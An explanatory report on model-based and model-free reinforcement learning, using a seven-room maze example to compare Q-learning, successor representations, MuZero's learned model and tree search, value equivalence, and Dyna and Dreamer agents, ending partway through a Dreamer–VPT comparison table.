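# Model-based reinforcement learning, and whether model-free agents learn world models anyway

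## What model-based and model-free mean

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its methods fall into two families. A model-based method has a model, either learned or supplied by its designers, that predicts what each action will do. It uses these predictions to choose actions or to train the rule that chooses them. A model-free method learns that rule, or a score for each action, directly from experience, and has no component trained to predict the environment. The distinction between the training methods is clear, but it is much less clear what a neural network contains after model-free training, and researchers disagree about whether capable agents learn to model their environment anyway.

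### States, actions and values

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ and returns a number, the reward. The transition function $P(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The agent usually does not know this function at the start. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. In partial observability, the current observation does not show the whole state, as when a robot in a maze sees only the wall in front of it. The agent then has to rely on memory.

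An action that brings nothing now may open the way to a large reward later, so the agent needs a measure that looks past the next step. The value of a state is the total future reward expected from it. The Q-value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the total expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Under the best possible policy, Q-values obey the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

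The star marks the best policy. $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The sum runs over all possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and the maximum picks the best action $a'$ in each. An action's value is therefore its expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the best action that can follow. As Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, the equation reduces a sum over an endless future to quantities from a single step. An agent that already has the right Q-values doesn't need to look ahead, because it can take the action with the highest Q-value.

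The two families get to those numbers differently. A model-based agent estimates $P$ and $R$ and then computes. It can apply the right-hand side of the equation to every state over and over until the numbers settle, a procedure known as value iteration, or it can search forward from where it stands. Q-learning, the standard model-free method, never estimates $P$. After each real step it moves one stored number towards what that step suggests:

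$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the state the agent actually reached, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the number moves. Other model-free methods adjust the policy itself, making actions that turned out well more likely, and many of these also learn a value estimate to steady the learning. Murphy's table of popular methods lists the functions each one learns, and only the model-based row includes the transition function.

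### One maze, two learners

A maze has seven rooms arranged in a ring. From the start, the agent can reach the goal in three moves through rooms A and B, or in four moves the other way, through C, D and E. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run; every other move gives 0. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Both learners have explored the whole ring. The Q-learner stores twelve numbers, one for each move out of each of the six rooms before the goal. The model-based agent stores a transition table (which room each move leads to) and a list of the rewards for entering each room. The first column of figures below gives the correct Q-values for this maze. The second gives them after the door between B and the goal has closed, so that trying to go through it leaves the agent in B. In the third, the door is open again, but entering D now gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while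 entering the old goal ends it with a reward of 0.

| Move | Original maze | Door closed | Reward moved to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 0.810 | 0.590 | 0.729 |
| Start to C | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.900 |
| A to B | 0.900 | 0.531 | 0.656 |
| A to start | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.810 |
| B to goal | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.000 |
| B to A | 0.810 | 0.590 | 0.729 |
| C to D | 0.810 | 0.810 | 1.000 |
| C to start | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.810 |
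| D to E | 0.900 | 0.900 | run over |
| D to C | 0.729 | 0.729 | run over |
| E to goal | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| E to D | 0.810 | 0.810 | 1.000 |

Suppose the door closes and someone puts each agent in room B, where it can discover the change. The model-based agent pushes the door once and updates one line of its transition table to show that the move from B towards the goal now leads back to B. Without taking another step in the maze, it recomputes the value of the route through A, which drops to 0.590, below the other route's 0.729. The next time the agent is at the start, it turns towards C. The drawback is computation, because the agent has to work the change back through the rooms before it can act on it.

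Six of the Q-learner's twelve numbers are now wrong, and pushing at the door corrects only one of them. Suppose the learning rate is 1, the fastest possible, which is safe here because nothing in the maze is random. Repeated pushes lower the entry for "B to goal" from 1 to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, where it stays because the entry for "B to A" is still 0.81. The entry for "start to A" has not changed, so when the agent is back at the start, it heads for the closed door again.

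On that walk the agent enters A, where the best entry is still 0.9, so the entry at the start stays at 0.81. The agent then crosses from A into B and lowers "A to B" to 0.729. The entry at the start falls to 0.656 only when the agent next crosses from the start into A, and from then on the agent prefers the long way round. If the door were ten rooms further away, the correction would have to pass back through ten more entries, each of which changes only when the agent makes that move again. With a more usual learning rate such as 0.1, each update closes only a tenth of the gap.

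Moving the reward disrupts the Q-learner even more, making all ten of its entries that still matter wrong. The model-based agent changes the rewards for two rooms, records that D ends the run, and recomputes. Placing the Q-learner in D to collect the reward doesn't teach it how to get there, because it stores scores for moves and has not made a move. It must first enter D from C, and then on a later run move from the start into C, before 0.9 replaces 0.729 at the start.

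Both changes imitate experiments that the psychologist Edward Tolman ran on rats. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) recreated the experiments as grid mazes and argued that the two kinds of algorithm differ categorically. A model-based learner can choose correctly at a distant start as soon as it has learned about the change at the place where it happened. A model-free learner generally cannot do so until it has travelled from the start to that place, however fast it learns.

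The model-based agent's advantage depends on having an accurate model. The ring is easy for it because its table already holds the other route. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, simulated agents ran mazes whose barriers moved. The model-free agents stayed near their old route and often failed. The model-based agents also had to explore extensively once their model was out of date, and they had no stored values to fall back on.

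An algorithm based on the successor representation falls between the two, passing one of Tolman's tests and failing the other. The successor representation is a table $M(s,s')$ of how often the agent can expect to visit each state $s'$ if it starts from $s$ and behaves as usual, with later visits discounted. The agent also keeps a weight $w(s')$ for the reward in each state, and the value of $s$ is the sum of $M(s,s')\,w(s')$ over all $s'$. Russek and colleagues let such an agent wander a maze, then placed it repeatedly at a newly rewarded spot. It took the shortest path there from the start on its first attempt, because changing the weight for that spot had updated the value of every state. When they blocked a passage, the agent walked towards the barrier, because the expected visits from rooms further back still included the rooms beyond it. The algorithm learns $M$ by the same sort of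 step-by-step correction as a model-free learner and holds no one-step transition table, but the researchers doubt that "model-free" is the right word for it because $M$ is itself a kind of long-run prediction. Their result also weakens the inference, which psychologists often draw, that an animal or a program is planning if it adapts at once to a moved reward. It may only have stored its predictions in a convenient form, so blocking a passage is a better way to test for planning.

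### What the label leaves open

The Q-learner in the ring contains only a table of twelve numbers, so it has no model of the ring. Large reinforcement learning systems replace the table with a neural network, which takes in an observation and puts out Q-values or action probabilities after many intermediate layers. Training adjusts those layers until the outputs are good. A model-free algorithm doesn't explicitly train the layers to predict the next state, but they may learn to do so if prediction improves the outputs. "Model-free" therefore describes an algorithm in which designers did not include a predictor and training does not reward prediction for its own sake. Whether the trained network predicts future states anyway is an empirical question.

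*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) draws the same distinction. The designers of a model-based system already know where the model is and how it got there. In a model-free system, researchers have to look for one, and there are reports of navigation agents with map-like memories. A network that engineers train as a predictor and call a "world model" need not contain one by the paper's definition, since good predictions don't guarantee that the network contains a simple representation of the world.

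### Three things called a world model

That last remark sounds paradoxical only because "world model" has several meanings. In reinforcement learning, it means a predictor. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any approximation $\hat{P}$ of the transition function $P$ whose error has a known limit, $|\hat{P}(s'|s,a) - P(s'|s,a)| \le \epsilon$. In a fully observed environment, predicting one step ahead is enough, because an agent can chain these predictions to work out what would happen under any policy, including one it has never followed.

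Research on the insides of neural networks often uses the same words for something that need not predict anything. The definition of Li and colleagues concerns a state representation, that is, internal activity that encodes how things are now. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world $W$ is the living room, a camera turns it into input by a function $\alpha$, and the first layers of the network, $f_1$, turn the input into internal activity. The network contains a world model $M$, here the robot's position on a floor plan, if some simple function $g$ reads that position off the activity and gets the same answer as a simple description $\varphi$ of the room itself:

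$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

In experiments, $g$ is usually a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given feature from a network's internal activity. It has to be simple because a sufficiently elaborate $g$ could do the modelling itself, and the network would be wrongly credited. Li and colleagues add two conditions to rule out trivial cases. In the ring of rooms, if the agent's input is the number of the room it is in, finding that number in the network doesn't show that the network learned a model, so they count a model as learned only if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. If the agent's task is to report its room, the network has to encode the number somewhere, so they call a model emergent only if no simple function could read it from the output either. They deliberately leave the effects of actions to later work, so an agent could meet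 all these conditions by encoding which room it is in, without encoding that the door from B leads to the goal.

In the remaining sense, a policy contains a world model if an outsider can work out the transition function from the agent's choices alone. Richens and colleagues use the term this way, and prove that under certain conditions this is possible for any agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals. The recovered model is a predictor, as in the ordinary reinforcement learning meaning, but the procedure doesn't use the network's activity, so it would work just as well if the policy were a printed list.

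This report uses "world model" in the reinforcement learning sense, to mean a predictor, because only a predictor can support planning. It calls other things known as world models "state representations". A world model is implicit if no designer built it in but someone can recover it from the agent's behaviour, values or internal activity.

### Three questions to put to an agent

Much of the disagreement over whether model-free agents learn world models comes from using evidence about one question to answer another. It helps to ask separately whether anyone can recover a model from the agent, whether the agent represents a model internally, and whether it uses a model to plan. Planning means choosing an action by first working out the results of several possible courses of action.

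Being able to recover a model of the environment from an agent's behaviour does not prove that the agent represents one. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts every next position in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a list. An observer could reconstruct the rules of the game from its answers, but it seems unhelpful to say that the list has a model of the game. Similarly, an environment's transition probabilities can follow mathematically from an agent's pattern of choices without any part of the agent computing them. Failing to recover a model from behaviour does not prove that the agent lacks one either. Richens and colleagues note that an agent might learn a good model but plan badly with it, in which case their procedure could miss a model that a probe would find.

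A network can also encode information about the world without using it. Li and colleagues imagine a layer whose activity has two parts, one that encodes the world and another that is the only part the rest of the network uses. A probe would find the encoded information, but deleting it would not change the agent's behaviour. Such accidents are likely in large networks, because even a linear probe has a lot of freedom in a space of thousands of dimensions. Researchers can test whether a network uses an encoded feature by changing the feature and seeing whether the output changes to match. A network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the experimenters fixed that neuron at one value or the other, the network produced negative or positive text accordingly. Even a real representation may explain only part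 of a network's behaviour. Networks trained on the board game Othello, for example, encode the board but still rely on brittle rules of thumb.

An intervention of this kind shows that the agent uses a state representation, but not that it plans. The vacuum cleaner may use its position on the floor plan at every moment and have learned one fixed response to each position. Changing the encoded position would then change its next turn, even though it never compares where different turns would lead. Evidence of planning has to concern the future. It could be activity that encodes what the agent will do or what will follow, choices that change when someone alters that activity, or a correct detour on the first visit after a door has closed somewhere else. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

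The reverse inference, from planning to having a model, is safer, because an agent that plans must get its predictions from somewhere, either its own network or a simulator its designers supplied. Those predictions can still be false. For example, before the model-based agent in the ring finds the closed door, it plans a route through B using a table with one wrong line.

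## MuZero: searching ahead with a learned model

The model-based agent in the ring of rooms kept its model in a table, which would be impossibly large for chess or a video game. MuZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind, trains a neural network to serve as the model and uses it to search ahead. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, also chose moves by searching, but its designers gave it a perfect simulator of each game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the simulator with a learned model in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, which *Nature* published in 2020.

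### Three learned functions

MuZero's model consists of three functions, which training adjusts together:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far, $o_1$ to $o_t$, into a hidden state $s^0$, an array of numbers that represents the current situation. In Atari games, the input is the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them, and the hidden state is a 6-by-6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. Because $g$ can run on its own output, MuZero can follow a line of play for many steps without new observations. The superscript $k$ counts these imagined steps. For any hidden state, the prediction function $f$ gives a value $v^k$ and a policy $p^k$, which is a probability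 for each action.

The dynamics function serves as the transition function $P(s'|s,a)$, but it outputs a single next state instead of a probability for each possible next state, so it cannot represent chance. Its states are also hidden states, whose numbers have no assigned meaning.

AlphaZero used the rules of the game to work out the position after each imagined move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero is given the legal moves only for the current position. Deeper in the search it relies on the network, which soon learns not to propose moves that never occur in its games. The search can continue past a checkmate, and the network is trained to keep predicting the same result there.

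### How the search chooses a move

Before each real move, MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search to build a tree of possible futures, with the current hidden state as the root. Each simulation starts at the root and chooses one action at a time until it reaches an action that no earlier simulation has tried. MuZero then calls $g$ once to get the new hidden state and $f$ once to get that state's value and policy. It adds the rewards predicted along the path to the discounted value at the end, and uses the total to update an average for every action on the path. Two orders of moves can lead to equivalent states, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that implementations usually keep them as separate branches because this makes the averages and counts simpler to maintain.

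At each branching point the search takes the action with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the simulations that have passed through the action, starting at 0, rather than a number stored from training as it was for the Q-learner. $N(s,a)$ counts those simulations, and the sum counts all simulations that have continued from $s$. The prior $P(s,a)$ is the probability that $f$ gave the action before any search. The factor $c$ grows very slowly with the number of visits and stays at about 1.25 in a small search. The second term is therefore a bonus for actions with a high prior and few simulations so far.

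Suppose MuZero faces a puzzle with two actions, left and right, and the only reward is 1 for solving it. Without discounting, a position's value is the estimated chance of solving the puzzle from there. At the root, the prior is 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right; after the first move, it is 0.5 for each. The prediction function gives the position after left a value of 0.4 and the one after right a value of 0.5. Going left twice leads to a position worth 0.2, and going right and then left leads to one worth 0.9. When scores tie, the search takes the action with the higher prior, or left if the priors are equal. To keep the tree two moves deep, a simulation that returns to a position at that depth counts its value again, whereas the real search would go one move further. MuZero also rescales its averages to lie between 0 and 1, which these numbers already do.

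| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Path | Value at the end | Visits (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | left | 0.4 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.500 | left, left | 0.2 | 2, 0 |
| 3 | 0.654 | 0.707 | right | 0.5 | 2, 1 |
| 4 | 0.733 | 0.933 | right, left | 0.9 | 2, 2 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 1.033 | right, left | 0.9 | 2, 3 |
| 6 | 0.859 | 1.046 | right, left | 0.9 | 2, 4 |

In the second simulation, left scores its average of 0.4 plus a bonus of $1.25 \times 0.6 \times 1/2 = 0.375$, while right has only a bonus of $1.25 \times 0.4 = 0.5$, so the search goes left again. It reaches a poor position, which lowers left's average to 0.3. Right's bonus has now grown to 0.707, so the third simulation goes right. The fourth reaches the position worth 0.9, and the search keeps going back there. At the end, right has an average of 0.8 and four of the six visits.

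MuZero picks its real move with probability proportional to $N^{1/T}$, where $N$ is the move's visit count and $T$ is the temperature. A lower temperature favours the most-visited move more strongly. At $T=1$ MuZero goes right two times in three, and at $T=0.25$, the setting late in Atari training, it goes right 94% of the time. Without search, the policy would have gone left 60% of the time.

### Training on the results of its own searches

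MuZero stores the observations, actions and rewards from its games, together with the results of its searches. To train the network, it picks a stored moment $t$, encodes the observations up to then, and runs the dynamics function along the next $K$ actions that it really took. Schrittwieser and colleagues used $K=5$. The loss adds up the errors at every step:

$$l_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\,l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\,\right] + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

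The term $l^r$ compares the predicted reward with the reward $u$ that MuZero received. The term $l^v$ compares the predicted value with a target $z$. In board games, $z$ is the final result. In Atari, it is the discounted reward over the next ten steps plus the search's discounted value estimate at the tenth. The term $l^p$ compares the predicted policy with $\pi$, the share of visits each action received in the search at that step. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small.

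In the puzzle, $l^p$ would push the policy from 60% left towards 67% right. The next search from that position would start from a better prior and could use its simulations to look deeper in the tree. The policy also gets better at playing without search, because it gradually learns to choose moves that MuZero first found by searching.

### Results, and what came after

MuZero slightly surpassed AlphaZero in Go, even though it used a smaller network for each position in the search tree, and matched it in chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested MuZero on 57 Atari games, using a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. After 20 billion frames of play, MuZero's median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best model-free system of the time. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the games, but it scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*,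 where the human score was 4,753. A second version, which reran its searches on old games to get fresh training targets, reached a median of 731% from 200 million frames, compared with 431% for the best model-free result with that much data.

Successors removed several of MuZero's restrictions. Murphy describes Stochastic MuZero, which handles games of chance such as backgammon; Sampled MuZero, which handles very large or continuous ranges of actions; and MuZero Unplugged, which learns from a fixed set of recorded play. EfficientZero needed far less experience. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), it reached 190% of the human score on average and 116% at the median after two hours of play per game. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the approach to continuous control, with half as many simulations as Sampled MuZero. *TransZero* (2025) speeds up the search by using transformers,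 the type of network behind today's language models, to expand parts of the tree in parallel, whereas MuZero has to compute hidden states one after another.

### What the model may leave out

MuZero is trained to predict only reward, value and policy, not the next screen, so its hidden state can omit anything those predictions don't need. Many earlier world models learned to predict whole observations, and used much of their capacity on details that don't affect the score, such as the pattern of a background.

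Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such a model has to get right. Take a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that gives each state a number. A Bellman update replaces the number at $s$ with the expected reward plus the discounted number at the next state:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\right]$$

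Here $\pi$ supplies the action $a$, and the environment supplies the reward and the next state $s'$. A model has its own version of the update, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, which uses predicted rewards and states. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v$ for every policy and function in those sets. Adding a policy or function can rule out more models, and if the sets contain all policies and all functions, only the true model is left.

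A value-equivalent model can therefore contain more errors if it has to give correct values for fewer policies. Suppose a model of the ring of rooms has one error, which is that moving from A towards B leads to E. Rooms B and E are both one move from the goal, so the model still gives the correct value of 0.9 for A under the best policy. It also gives 0.9 for A under a policy that turns back at B but goes on to the goal from E, although the true value is 0 because the agent would shuttle between A and B for ever. If the door between B and the goal then closed, an agent planning with this model would still set off through A, even after recording that the door was shut.

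A year later, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the condition. It required a model to give the right total value for each policy, but not the right result for every single update. Many different models can meet this condition even when the set contains every policy, and planning perfectly with any of them yields a policy that is optimal in the real environment. One such model, for a grid of four connected rooms, included many diagonal moves that the real grid did not allow, but its errors cancelled out in the values. An agent can therefore plan perfectly with a model whose transitions are false, so successful planning does not show that the model is an accurate map of the environment.

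MuZero doesn't get this guarantee. Grimm and colleagues showed, for a simplified version of its loss, that a low loss limits the model's error in evaluating MuZero's current policy, but optimal planning requires the right values for all deterministic policies. When they added a loss term for policies that the agent had followed earlier in training, its median Atari score improved slightly. The values may also be wrong because losses of MuZero's type, as researchers normally use them, do not always lead to the correct model and value function. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* and proposed corrections.

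### Testing the model on unfamiliar plans

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how well MuZero's model predicts the results of actions the agent wouldn't usually take. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game *Breakout*. They then fed sequences of actions to each agent's model, added up the discounted rewards it predicted, and compared the total with what the same actions earned in the real environment.

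For the agent's own policy, the model's predictions a few steps ahead were almost perfect, but the errors grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested. That horizon was the number of steps the model had been run for in training, which was ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in *Breakout*. He et al. also tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. Models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits planning, because a search can't discover a better policy if the model undervalues it.

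To isolate the model's contribution to the search, the researchers replaced the value network with random play inside the model, and ran the search with both the usual prior and a uniform one. With the uniform prior, searching in the true environment worked well, but searching in the learned model worked only partly in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and *Breakout*. With the usual prior, searching in the learned model improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than searching in the true environment did, and brought no improvement in *Breakout*. Measurements in Cart Pole suggested that the prior helped by keeping the search close to what the agent would have done anyway, where the model's predictions were better.

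This test was severe because searches in Lunar Lander ran up to 128 steps ahead in a model trained to predict only ten, and MuZero normally relies on its value network to avoid such long rollouts. The conclusions also may not carry over to systems with extra losses. EfficientZero adds a loss that trains its dynamics function to match the hidden state computed from the next real observation, which leaves the model less freedom to omit information.

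The original Go experiments look much better for the model. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave a trained MuZero ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it still played about as well as AlphaZero, which had a perfect simulator. In Atari, longer searches stopped helping at about 100 simulations. The Go searches used the normal prior and value network, so they probably considered mostly plausible moves. They show that the model is good enough for strong play, but they don't show how well it predicts the results of strange moves.

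### How much the search contributes

MuZero plans because its designers built search into it. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) asked how much of its success depends on planning at the moment of decision. They compared versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Atari games and simulated robots. They scored each version on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0% and the full system gets 100%.

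| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training, when it gave the policy better targets and led the agent to more useful experience. After training, the policy could keep most of its performance without search. In a separate comparison that left out Go, turning search off in fully trained agents lowered their performance by 7.4 percentage points. Only Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, depended strongly on search after training. An agent can also use a model only for training, as Dreamer does when it trains a policy on imagined rollouts.

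The search during training did not have to be deep either, since limiting the tree to two steps still gave reasonable results in Sokoban and Go. Jinke He and colleagues cite later work in which an improved search played strong Go with only two or four simulations per move. Hamrick and colleagues see their findings partly as a criticism of the tests, since many environments used to study planning may not require much of it.

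A poor model only partly explains why search adds so little after training. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents a perfect simulator, scores rose by a median of only about two percentage points. When they replaced the tree search with one that tried every action in turn and ignored the prior, performance collapsed, even with the simulator. The likely cause was that the value function gave poor estimates for positions the agent seldom reached. Like the model, it seems to be reliable mainly for situations close to the agent's own play.

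That matters most when the environment changes, which is when the model-based agent in the ring had its clearest advantage. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified *Pac-Man* and then put them in new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but beyond that scores fell sharply. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but the agents still scored far below what they would have if trained on the new mazes. Unlike the agent in the ring, MuZero doesn't recompute every value from its model. Its search uses values and priors that its networks learned in the old mazes, so predicting each move correctly isn't enough for it to play well in the new ones.

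## Dreamer: practising inside a learned model

MuZero searches with its model before every move. An agent can instead use its model between moves to train a policy on simulated experience, and the policy then acts without searching. Richard Sutton built this idea into Dyna, a design for learning agents from around 1990. In Dyna, "no planning intervenes between perception and action" (*Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, 1991).

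### Dyna: real steps and simulated ones

A Dyna agent uses each real step both to update its values, as a model-free learner would, and to record the resulting state and reward in its model. It then takes some simulated steps. For each one, it picks a state and an action, uses the model to predict the next state and reward, and updates its values as it would after a real step. In Dyna-Q, that update is the Q-learning rule.

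In the ring of rooms, a Dyna-Q agent that has pushed at the closed door once can simulate all the other moves in its model, whereas the plain Q-learner had to make them again. After enough simulated moves, the Dyna-Q agent's twelve numbers settle at the values in the "door closed" column, and it turns towards C the next time it is at the start. Value iteration gives the same numbers, but Dyna-Q reaches them one move at a time and can stop to act whenever it needs to.

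In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested Dyna on a 6-by-9 maze with a reward only at the goal. Without simulated steps, the agent learned just the last move on its first run and about one more move on each later run. With 100 simulated steps for every real one, it usually followed the shortest path by its fourth run.

He then changed the maze so that the agents' models became wrong. When he blocked the short route and opened a longer one, Dyna-Q found the new route after about 800 steps. When he opened a shortcut and left the old route alone, ordinary Dyna-Q never found it, because its model still had a wall there and nothing on the old route contradicted the model. Only a version with a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time found the shortcut. Its extra exploration slightly lowered its rate of reward while the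 maze stayed the same.

### The model that Dreamer learns

Sutton's agents kept their models in tables. Dreamer, a series of systems by Danijar Hafner and others, does the same kind of practice with neural networks and can learn from images. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, described the third version, DreamerV3, and *Nature* published the work in 2025. At the centre of its model are three functions:

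$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current input, such as a screen image, and $h_t$ is a running memory of past events, which helps the agent handle partial observability. The encoder $q$ takes the image and the memory and produces $z_t$, a compact code for the present moment. The dynamics predictor $p$ predicts that code from the memory alone. If its predictions are good, the model can keep running without images. Both functions output probabilities and sample a code from them, so the model can represent chance, which MuZero's model cannot. Further networks use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to predict the reward, predict whether the episode continues, and reconstruct the image.

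The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

The prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ penalises errors in the reconstructed image, the reward and the continuation signal. The other two losses both measure the gap between the encoder's probabilities and the predictor's. The dynamics loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ holds the encoder fixed and moves the predictor towards it, while the representation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ holds the predictor fixed and moves the encoder, so that the codes become easier to predict.

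That second adjustment is risky, because the easiest code to predict is one that never changes and contains no information about the image. Giving the adjustment a low weight of 0.1 helps prevent this. Both losses also switch off once the gap falls below about 1.44 bits, so that training concentrates on the prediction loss.

Dreamer's model learns to reconstruct the image, unlike MuZero's. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the codes, and found that Dreamer's performance depended mostly on reconstruction.

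### Imagined rollouts

Dreamer trains two more networks on what the model produces. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates values. Training starts from a stored moment of real play and runs the model forward for up to 16 steps without further images. At each imagined step, the actor picks an action, the memory $h$ updates, and the dynamics predictor supplies the next code. The model also predicts a reward and whether the episode continues.

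The critic's training target for each imagined state combines predicted rewards with the critic's own estimates. In its usual form, with $v$ for the critic's estimate, the calculation is:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, c_t\left[(1-\lambda)\,v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R_{t+1}\right]$$

The factor $c_t$ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target relies on the rest of the rollout rather than on the critic's estimate for the next state. At the end of the rollout, the critic's estimate stands in for all later rewards.

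Suppose Dreamer imagines walking from the start of the ring through A and B to the goal, and the critic values the start at 0.5, A at 0.6 and B at 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, working backwards gives a target of 1 for B, $0.9 \times (0.4 + 0.5) = 0.81$ for A, and $0.9 \times (0.3 + 0.405) \approx 0.63$ for the start. All three targets are higher than the critic's estimates, so the critic raises its estimates and the actor becomes more likely to make those three moves. If the targets had been lower than the estimates, the actor would have become less likely to make them. Repeated practice brings the estimates towards the correct values of 1 for B, 0.9 for A and 0.81 for the start.

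The actor learns only from imagined rollouts, while the critic also learns from a smaller share of real experience. Dreamer divides the differences between target returns and the critic's estimates by the spread of recent returns, so that the same settings work for tasks with very different rewards. It doesn't scale up small returns, because that would amplify noise in tasks where rewards are rare.

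When Dreamer acts in the real environment, it encodes the current image and draws an action from the actor, without comparing alternatives. This needs much less computation than MuZero's search, but new information takes longer to affect behaviour. If the door in the ring closes, MuZero can use a corrected model in its next search, whereas Dreamer's actor may need more imagined practice before it turns the other way, unless it has already learned from similar closures to act on the information in its memory.

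### From DreamerV3 to Dreamer 4

With the same settings for every task, DreamerV3 outperformed many specialised systems across more than 150 tasks, including robot control, 3D mazes and Atari games. It beat MuZero on 57 Atari games after 200 million frames each, using a fraction of the computation. On 30 tasks in 3D environments, it did better after 100 million frames than two strong model-free systems did after a billion steps.

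Dreamer's best-known result comes from the video game Minecraft. To get a diamond, a player has to find or make a series of 12 items in the right order, in a world that is different every time. Every DreamerV3 agent the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, with no human examples, using one graphics processor for nine days. The task was easier than the ordinary game in some ways, since the agent had simplified crafting commands and the researchers made blocks easier to break.

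In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) set Dreamer 4 a harder problem than earlier versions had faced. It had to learn to play with the ordinary mouse and keyboard from 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, without interacting with the game during training.

In the first of three training phases, a transformer learned to predict the video from past frames and actions. The researchers then added outputs for actions and rewards, and trained the agent to imitate the contractors. In the last phase, the agent practised on rollouts inside the model, and only its policy and value outputs changed.

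Dreamer can be compared with OpenAI's VPT, an earlier agent that learned mainly by imitating people in online videos. The hours and results below come from the two Dreamer papers.

| Agent | Hours of contractor play | Hours of web video | Hours of live practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | none | none | 1,400 | Every trained agent found diamonds |
| VPT, imitation only | 2,500 | 270,000 | none | Sticks in 53% of episodes |
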